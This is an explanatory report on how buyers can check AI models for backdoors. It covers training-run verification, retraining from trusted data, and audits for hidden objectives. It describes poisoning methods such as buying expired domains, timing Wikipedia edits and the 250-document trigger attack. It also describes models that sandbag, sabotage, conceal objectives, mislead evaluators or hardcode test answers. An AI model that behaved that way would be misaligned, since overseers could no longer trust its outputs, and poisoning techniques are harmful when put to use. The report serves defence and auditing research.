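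Proofs of fine-tuning have reached much larger models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved individual steps of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the slowest model of that size, one step on one example took 249 seconds to prove and 554 seconds to produce the commitments, on a single GPU. At that rate, proofs and commitments for fine-tuning on 10,000 examples one at a time would take about 93 days, although several GPUs could share the work. Proving the full training of a large language model remains far out of reach.

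Some newer systems are faster because they prove less. Liang and colleagues' system proves how well a committed model scores on a test that the auditor chooses afterwards. They estimate that proving this would take about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, but a backdoored model can still score well. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to an approved dataset without proving every training step. Like the dataset test by Huang and colleagues, it can't rule out that the model also learned from other data.

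Secrecy also makes poisoning harder to find. A proof of training is still valid if the supplier's committed dataset contains poisoned examples, and the buyer can't search the data for them. The supplier would have to let a trusted auditor see the data and check that it matches the commitment.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change a program running in it. The hardware hashes the training program when it loads. The program then trains the model and reports the hashes of its input data and final weights. The hardware signs all these hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The buyer checks this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificate.

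Nobody has to repeat the training, so rounding differences don't matter, and the data can stay private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of several hospitals pooling patient records to train a diagnostic model. The hospitals would receive only the model and an attestation of who contributed data and how the training worked.

The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Allen and colleagues warn that moving large amounts of data in and out adds a lot of overhead, and that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use, are a recurring problem. An attacker who extracted the signing key could forge attestations for training that never happened. A supplier who trains on its own machines has the best opportunity to try this, so a buyer may prefer machines that the supplier doesn't operate.

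| Method | Main cost | What the buyer relies on | Undeclared examples in one short segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled re-runs (Jia and colleagues) | Repeating part of the training | A genuine log and a suitable tolerance | Missed unless the verifier samples that segment, and possibly even then |
| Data tests (Choi and colleagues) | About 1.3% of training, plus any re-runs | A verifier who can see the data and weights | Probably missed |
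| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | Training about five times slower, plus the replays | Honest auditors and sound replay software | Caught if someone replays that segment |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | Minutes for each example in each step | Cryptographic assumptions | Caught if the proof covers every step |
| Secure hardware | Some slowdown, and suitable machines | The manufacturer, and a key nobody has stolen | Caught if the program records all its inputs |

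### Why "verified" does not mean "no backdoor"

If one of these methods works perfectly and covers the entire run, the buyer knows that the weights came from the declared code, data, starting weights and seed. Any of those could still be the source of a backdoor.

Donaghy and colleagues write that their system lets auditors detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. That is true if auditors cover the run, but an attacker could have poisoned the disclosed data. Open-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, about 72% of them from a general collection of web pages. The team relied mainly on the original collections' filters and added three of its own, none aimed at poisoning. If 250 documents were poisoned, or about one in 1.3 million, every replay would reproduce the resulting backdoor exactly.

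The declared code can also plant a backdoor openly if reviewers don't understand what it does. Real training code contains many special rules. Open-1B's program skips five steps whenever the gradients exceed a certain size, which happened twice, and it recalculates the scale for rounding weights at every step. Both rules have good engineering reasons, but an insider could give similar reasons for a rule that changes the loss on a few unusual examples. If the declared run is a fine-tune, a backdoor in the starting weights may survive it.

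### Who chose the random numbers

Clean data and honest-looking code don't rule out a backdoor if the supplier controls the random numbers. In the July 2026 theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, backdoored training differs from honest training only in how the trainer generates the random first layer. If the supplier just declares the starting weights, an auditor can replay the whole run without finding a discrepancy, even though the model has a backdoor.

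This attack depends on drawing the first layer to fit the attacker's secret pattern. If the layer must instead come from a public generator and a short seed, an attacker who has already chosen a pattern can only try different seeds. The demonstration network's first layer has 256 outputs, and the chance that a randomly generated layer keeps the pattern's effect on every output below half a standard deviation is about 1 in $10^{107}$. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4 billion attempts. The attacker could also search for a pattern that suits each layer, but that is the same hard problem that outsiders face.

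A free choice among billions of seeds could still help with other attacks, such as those that depend on the order of the training data. A buyer who commissions a model can prevent this by generating the seed jointly with the supplier:

1. The supplier sends the buyer hashes of the code, the data and a secret random number $a$.
2. The buyer replies with its own random number $b$.
3. The supplier reveals $a$, the buyer checks it against the hash, and both compute the seed as $H(a, b)$.

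Neither side can steer the result as long as the other chooses at random. The supplier could still abandon the process when it sees a seed it dislikes, so the buyer should treat a request to start again as a warning sign.

A supplier with many customers can't do this with each of them. It could instead publish the hashes of its code and data, then take the seed from a later public draw, such as a national lottery. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data, which requires no outside source, but the supplier can change a comma in one document to get a new seed and try again. Open-1B was trained with the seed 42, a convention among programmers that leaves little room for choice. All these arrangements have to be in place before training starts, so they can't help with a model already trained without them.

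### The lesson from compilers

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor in a compiler. A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run. Whenever Thompson's compiler processed the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Whenever it processed its own source code, it added the code for both of these steps to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the source, and the backdoor would persist in every later version.

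Reproducible builds, in which independent people compile the same source code and compare the results, reveal whether a supplier tampered with the finished program. They don't reveal Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same infected compiler, because all the copies match. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling addresses this by using a second, unrelated compiler. The tester uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting program to compile the same code again. If the source code accurately represents the suspect compiler and the process is repeatable, the final program should match that compiler bit for bit. To escape this test, an attacker would have to infect both compilers in compatible ways.

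The same weakness could affect replays of a training run. Auditors of Open-1B all depend on Gensyn's library of arithmetic operations, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If the library contained a hidden step, replays on Apple and NVIDIA hardware could agree and all be wrong. The equivalent of Wheeler's test would be to replay the run with a second library, written by someone else, that follows exactly the same rounding rules. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design on the same data with PyTorch, a standard library, but that run used a different number format, so its weights could not match Open-1B's bit for bit.

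Even a perfect match would be less useful for a model than for a compiler. Wheeler's test shows that a program corresponds to its source code, which a skilled person can then read for malicious instructions. A model's source includes its training data, and reading 332 million documents would not reveal what rules the network learned from them. Wheeler's method also relies on two correct compilers producing programs that behave the same way. Two untampered training runs with different seeds produce models whose outputs differ on some inputs, so a difference is not by itself evidence of tampering.

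## Retraining from trusted data

A buyer that can't rule out a backdoor in a supplier's weights can discard them and train a new model. This removes any backdoor that exists only in the weights, even an undetectable one. A backdoor in the architecture would survive if the buyer reused the supplier's design, and poisoned training data would give the new model a backdoor as easily as it would the supplier's.

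The buyer can train from scratch, fine-tune a base model it trusts, or repeat the training of a model whose data and code are public.

### Training from scratch

Retraining is realistic for the hospital's X-ray classifier because training is short and the hospital has its own scans with its radiologists' verdicts. It should use those scans instead of a public X-ray collection, because it was originally worried, among other things, that a public collection might be poisoned. Retraining won't necessarily fix weaknesses that nobody planted. If the label from the portable machine caused errors in the vendor's model, it may cause errors in the new one too.

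Small language models are also cheap to train. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters that cost about $286, including data preparation and testing. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model with roughly 2 billion parameters, trained on consumer graphics cards in about 22,500 GPU-hours for under $5,090. Models of this size can do narrow jobs, but they probably couldn't draft discharge letters to the hospital's standard.

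### Fine-tuning a trusted base

The insurance company was considering a small firm's fine-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B. It could instead download the base model from Qwen and fine-tune it on its own past claims and summaries. It would then not have to trust the firm, its staff or its data. The company could also read everything it trains on, since 10,000 examples at a minute each would take one person about a month. It has to start from Qwen's base model rather than the firm's version, because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

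The company would still be trusting Qwen, which publishes the weights of its models but not the full training data. *Introducing Olmicro*, published by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) on 30 November 2026, presents five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. If one of them summarises claims well enough, the company could use it instead and examine how Ai2 trained it.

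### Repeating a public training run

A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. A small example is Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues trained so that anyone could replay its training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the *Olmo 3* models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, together with the data, code and checkpoints from every stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in its main training phase. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

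Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. *Apertus* (2025) puts the main run of the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model at about 6 million GPU-hours, or $12 million at the same price. The model's developers estimate that a new run would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which would cost nearly $18 million. Repeating Apertus 1.5 would cost more, because its training continued from that model.

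These figures leave out the work of finding a good recipe, which someone repeating a published run can skip. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work sometimes accounts for 82% of a training effort.

Few models come with everything needed to repeat their training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Even that definition allows developers to describe data without sharing it. The model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) meets the definition, but one of its data sources is under a commercial licence, so outsiders can't download the whole dataset.

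The buyer may also have to accept a weaker model. Ettinger and colleagues' best model outscored Qwen 3 32B on a 2025 mathematics competition, 78.1 to 70.9, but scored lower on a set of hard science questions, 57.5 to 67.3. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues still described fully open models as behind models released with only their weights.

A retrained model will probably not match the original exactly. The mismatch matters for proving that a declared training run took place, but not for a buyer who will use the retrained model instead of the supplier's. The buyer should choose its own random seed and starting weights, because reusing the supplier's could carry over a backdoor hidden in them. If the buyer later audits the supplier's model, it can compare that model with the one it trained independently.

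### What makes data trusted

A dataset's reputation rests on what its curators collected, which may differ from what a buyer downloads today. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have expired. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

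The team bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests they received. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model they trained on it gave a particular image the attacker's chosen label 60% of the time. This attack targeted individual images and had no trigger, but an attacker could plant a backdoor the same way.

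A buyer who retrains from an old list of image URLs could end up with a backdoor that the supplier's model never had, if an attacker bought domains on the list after the supplier downloaded the images.

Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia, even though its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Many training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the program that makes these snapshots visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit a page just before the program copies it, and the malicious version stays in the snapshot after editors correct the live page.

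Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a hash of every item, and taking snapshots in random order or after a delay. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the hashes. But hashes help only if someone checks them, and the team found that nearly all the independent download tools for two older face datasets ignored them. Checking hashes also can't detect a page that was already malicious when the curators collected it.

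The team checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had carried out the domain attack and found none. The one suspicious domain was showing advertisements.

### The 250-document experiment

Even a large amount of clean text may not dilute a few bad pages, which would make retraining less safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) provides evidence for this. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size normally got 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount.

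The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They aimed to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

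The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. In the other, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

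The main experiment tested only one simple behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Commercial models are often trained on far more text. Olmo 3 32B was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its first stage, 21 times as many as the largest models in the experiment.

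A buyer should still not rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset, through Wikipedia alone. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter models.

### Searching a billion documents

Suppose a dataset has $N$ documents, $k$ of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads some chosen at random. By the rule of three, the reviewer must read about $3N/k$ documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, the reviewer must read about 12 million, which would take about 100 years of full-time work at one minute each.

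Reviewers must also recognise a poisoned document when they read it. Random gibberish is easy to notice, but they could miss a plausible page with a subtle purpose. If they recognised only one poisoned document in ten, they would have to read 120 million documents. If the poisoned documents all contained the same phrase, reviewers who found one could find the rest with a text search.

A program can check every document instead. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. The buyer could delete them all without sorting through them and lose only 0.1% of the data. False alarms do much less harm here than when they lead an auditor to reject a whole model.

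The remaining 25 poisoned documents would be well below the 100 that failed in the experiment. But an attacker who expected this filter could plant 2,500 documents so that about 250 got through. Filtering also requires recognizing poisoned documents, which is harder when another model wrote the data.

### Data written by other models

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

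1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It often names cats more than it did before.

In the original work, the trait passed between models that shared a base model, but not between unrelated ones. The proposed explanation was that training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's if both models started from the same weights.

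The insurance company might be tempted to fine-tune a clean copy of Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 summaries written by the small firm's model. The two models would share a base, so reading every summary might not reveal what the new model would inherit.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. In one test, the student named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one.

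In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found it between unrelated models, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every student in the control group, and the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, these figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points, though the largest increase was still 61 points. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Using a teacher with a different base therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

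Ordinary text seems to carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a Gemma 3 model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a temperature conversion. After training on the remaining answers from the pro-Reagan model, Qwen3-14B favoured Reagan in 96% of tests and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%, compared with 0% after training on clean answers.

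None of the 11 defences tested on the data reliably stopped the attack. One was a filter built with exact knowledge of how the attack worked, and another used a different model to paraphrase every answer. In another version of the attack, a password switches the preference on, which makes it a backdoor.

This attack works only when a large share of the training data is poisoned. In the main tests, every example came from the biased teacher. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A company that writes most of its own examples is therefore at less risk from this attack.

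Filtering can itself leave a pattern in the data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that a filter removed between 39% and 84% of a biased teacher's outputs. In one case, only 22 of the 60 original prompts still had any examples. The selection of prompts that remain might carry the bias even if each remaining example is harmless, although the researchers could not establish what carried it.

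Some training methods leave no teacher-generated text to check. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student more consistently this way than through number lists. Instella-MoE's final training stage used a form of on-policy distillation, so anyone repeating it would have to trust the teachers as well as the data.

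### Where the trust goes

| What the buyer does | Who can no longer plant a backdoor | Whom the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trains from scratch on its own data | The supplier and its data sources | Its own staff, and whoever provides its software and hardware |
| Fine-tunes a trusted base | The supplier of the rejected fine-tune | The same people, plus the base model's developer and that developer's data sources |
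| Repeats a public training run | Anyone who could alter only the original weights or random numbers | The same people as when training from scratch, plus the authors of the public data and code |

The buyer's own staff can be the weakest point. A large supplier may have several people review each change to its training code, while the hospital may have one data scientist who chooses the scans, writes the code and runs the training. If that person is dishonest or careless, retraining makes the hospital less safe. A second person should at least check the code and record hashes of the data and finished weights. If the hospital rents its GPUs, it also has to trust the company that operates them.

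Retraining is most useful when the threat is a dishonest insider at the supplier, altered weights, or rigged random numbers, and the buyer has data that few outsiders could have changed. It does little against poisoned web pages if the buyer trains on the same pages. If the retrained model is weaker than the supplier's, its ordinary mistakes can also do more harm than an unlikely backdoor would.

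The hospital should therefore seriously consider training its own X-ray classifier. For discharge letters, spending $2.75 million to repeat Olmo 3's training would protect the hospital if someone had tampered with Ai2's weights, but it would still be relying on the same web pages. It would probably do better to fine-tune a well-known developer's base model on letters its own doctors wrote.

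## Whether finding planted backdoors shows that auditors could find unplanted objectives

If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own doctors' letters, a supplier can't hide something in the fine-tuning data, but the model could still have a bad goal that nobody planted. For example, if a developer trains a model to write discharge letters by rewarding the ones that busy doctors approve, the model might learn to write letters that look complete even when they leave out something important. Researchers use the term "hidden objective" for a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal, whether someone planted it or it arose in training.

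*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored model to one that behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. The post is from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the group behind the theoretical game in which an attacker plants a backdoor with a random trigger. Both kinds of model do well on ordinary inputs and badly when certain clues are present, but the second develops its objective through ordinary training rather than getting it from an attacker. A buyer could learn nothing about such an objective from a valid signature. Retraining might not remove it either, because ARC thinks a new model would probably have the same problem.

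### The argument for the proxy

Nobody has a labelled collection of models that acquired hidden objectives in ordinary training, so nobody can measure how many an auditor would catch. Researchers use model organisms instead, which are models that they deliberately train to have a known flaw. They then test whether auditors who don't know the flaw can find it. The argument for treating success as evidence about real models is:

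1. Auditors can find objectives that researchers have planted.
2. An objective that arose in training would leave similar traces in the model's outputs and activations.
3. Auditors of a real model would know about as much as the auditors in the tests, and would look as hard.
4. Auditors could therefore find objectives that arose in training.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model and another investigates it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that grade answers during training, even where those systems were wrong, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the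 model. Few buyers get the training data, so most have less access than the successful teams had.

The game had only one model, so it could not show how often auditors raise false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added harmless decoys. Sandbagging means concealing abilities during a test. One team trained two models to score worse unless the prompt contained a password, and trained three harmless models to have distracting habits, such as using double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to query the models and inspect their activations. They identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

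The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, no better than if they had flagged every model. Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too.

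Auditors did much better in an auditing game at Anthropic in January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

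The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but that evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed less serious misbehaviour. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Concealment probably explains much of the difference between these two games. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide from auditors, and some wrote about their plans in their private reasoning. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. Each game had only five models, too few to give a reliable detection rate, but together the results suggest that auditors can find open sabotage and have trouble detecting concealed underperformance.

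### How the training method changed the results

AuditBench tests many more models, 56 in total. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked.

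The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied text openings, which the model under test then continued without the usual chat format.

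The training method made a large difference to the success rate. Averaged across tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training against disclosure. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

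Tools that read or change a model's activations raised the success rate in the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%. In both groups with the stronger training against disclosure, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Some tools misled the agent. For example, steering a model's activations towards "honesty" often made the model claim faults it didn't have.

A more capable agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, so the percentages may already be out of date. The gap between the groups matters more for the proxy argument. If switching from one artificial training method to another can more than halve the success rate, results from either method are weak evidence about objectives that arise in ordinary training.

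### Probes that worked on sleeper agents

The probes that Anthropic tested on its sleeper agents in 2024 are among the most impressive results on planted behaviour. The simplest probe needed only two short texts. In one, the model answered "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI, and in the other it answered "yes". The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction $d$, then scored each new prompt $x$ by how far its activations $h(x)$ lay along that direction:

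$$d = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

The score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or the trigger.

However, the backdoor was unusually easy to see. The best of 1,000 random directions had a ROC-AUC of 0.953. In one middle layer, the activations for coding questions differed most by whether the model was about to misbehave. Anthropic suggests this may partly result from how it planted the backdoor, and says it is an open question whether natural deception would be as visible.

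*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this more directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The researchers rewarded a coding model with 7 billion parameters for passing the two simplest tests of each program, as a stand-in for a quick human check. Although nobody trained the model to deceive, human evaluators with up to ten minutes per program accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, compared with 29.6% before this training. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote.

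A probe similar to Anthropic's worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on this model, even after the researchers replaced the probe's single direction with a small neural network and tested many settings.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether success at detecting planted behaviour carries over to unplanted behaviour, and the probe failed it. But it is one test on a small, old model, and the two tasks differ. A sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, which gives a probe something to detect. The coding model may have had no internal signal that distinguished a misleading program from an honest attempt. If so, a better probe might not help, and the buyer would have to check the programs directly.

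### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly all the training examples concern the planted behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much this can help an auditor. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on $N = 10{,}000$ unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

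$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the model's activation at token $j$ of text $x_i$. They then translated the average difference into words, or added it to the activations as the model wrote. For one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary", even though the texts had nothing to do with baking.

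An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without them identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances. The researchers think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring text about cake. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so this method might miss an objective that arose during such training. It also requires a copy of the model from before the objective appeared.

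In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) also urge caution about extrapolating from such models. But they point out that the later stages of training a leading model are probably much narrower than its initial training, so some real objectives might leave traces like these.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning set, which greatly reduced the traces in their tests. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), a later study with more controls, found that this doesn't reliably work. The researchers planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the same habit about equally often. They then tried to identify the habits with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about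 another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to identify in two of the eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

The two findings may be compatible. In Minder and colleagues' tests, mixing in other data also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one Llama model, and a weaker belief may leave a weaker trace. Szablewski and colleagues largely removed that effect by matching how often the habits appeared.

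More realistic training often made the habits harder to identify. When the researchers worked a habit into the model's original preference training, the oracle was right only 10.8% of the time. When they trained a second model on the outputs of one that already had the habit, the oracle correctly identified the habit in 16.3% of these second models, compared with 41.1% of the models with directly planted habits. All the models had about 1 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But Szablewski and colleagues give good reason to think that tests on ordinary model organisms make these tools look better than they are.

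### Knowing that there is something to find

AuditBench plants a behaviour in every model and tells its agent to identify it, but an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Ten guesses are acceptable in a benchmark that requires only one to be correct, but a buyer who received ten guesses would have to investigate them all.

The benchmark may also penalise the discovery of real flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing unwanted behaviours before planting new ones. If the agent reported an existing behaviour instead of the planted one, the investigation would count as a failure.

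Knowing what kind of behaviour to look for helps even more. In one AuditBench case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. A tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing until they knew which politician the models favoured. Nobody can give auditors such a hint about an unplanted objective.

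### Why an unplanted objective might be easier to find

An attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would think of, such as a random string. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would tie a behaviour to such a string. It reinforces whatever scores well across many examples, so a bad behaviour learned this way should appear in many situations. The coding model, for example, wrote misleading programs in response to ordinary programming problems.

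Auditors have found some behaviours they did not plant. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours and also found a tendency for Claude 4's conversations to drift into "spiritual bliss". Haselhorst and colleagues applied activation matching to Qwen2.5-7B, looking for political censorship they had not planted. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups of prompts came first, one version of their method scored 0.54, against an average of 0.16 for random orderings. This is encouraging, but only two of the 518 groups counted as relevant, and the other version scored only 0.30. The censorship may also have been a deliberate choice by the model's developer.

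Planted behaviour can also be harder to detect than unplanted behaviour, because the model can learn it without the reasoning that might otherwise have led to it. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to plan in writing. The researchers point out that a model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to resist the auditors.

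These points apply better to bad habits than to a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Such a model's trigger could be any sign of real use that testers can't imitate, such as access to a company's live systems. ARC makes a similar point about its own theory, which assumes a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about its situation. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model that recognised their audit might pass it and still commit sabotage in real use.

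### What a better proxy would require

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three requirements for a model organism:

- It shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
- Its written reasoning and activations look like the original model's on ordinary prompts.

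Researchers have usually measured only the planted behaviour, but two model organisms can show it equally often even if one can no longer answer an ordinary question without repeating itself. That damage can make an audit easier or harder. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with a tool that translates activations into words (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues also planted demographic biases in medical models. Among models biased by the patient's gender, those that conversed better showed fewer clues to the bias, while among those biased by race, the more medically accurate models showed more.

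Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on single target answers. They advise against routinely adding chat data, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their last step is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one example, the planted bias appeared about as often when $q$ was reduced from 1 to 0.8, and the model's other behaviour moved closer to the original model's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak.

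These checks reduce the side effects of planting a behaviour, but they don't show that a natural objective would look the same as a planted one. An objective that developed over a long training run might change much more of the model, so a model that closely matches the original isn't necessarily realistic. Wang and colleagues also warn that researchers could tune their models to score well on these measures without making them more realistic.

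A better test of auditors would therefore use several training methods, including Szablewski and colleagues' more realistic ones. It should include some harmless models, and the auditors should not know how many. It should also include models like the misleading coding model, which has faults that nobody planted but that careful testing has established. Such models are rare, but even a few would directly test whether auditors who find planted faults can also find unplanted ones.

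### What a clean audit implies

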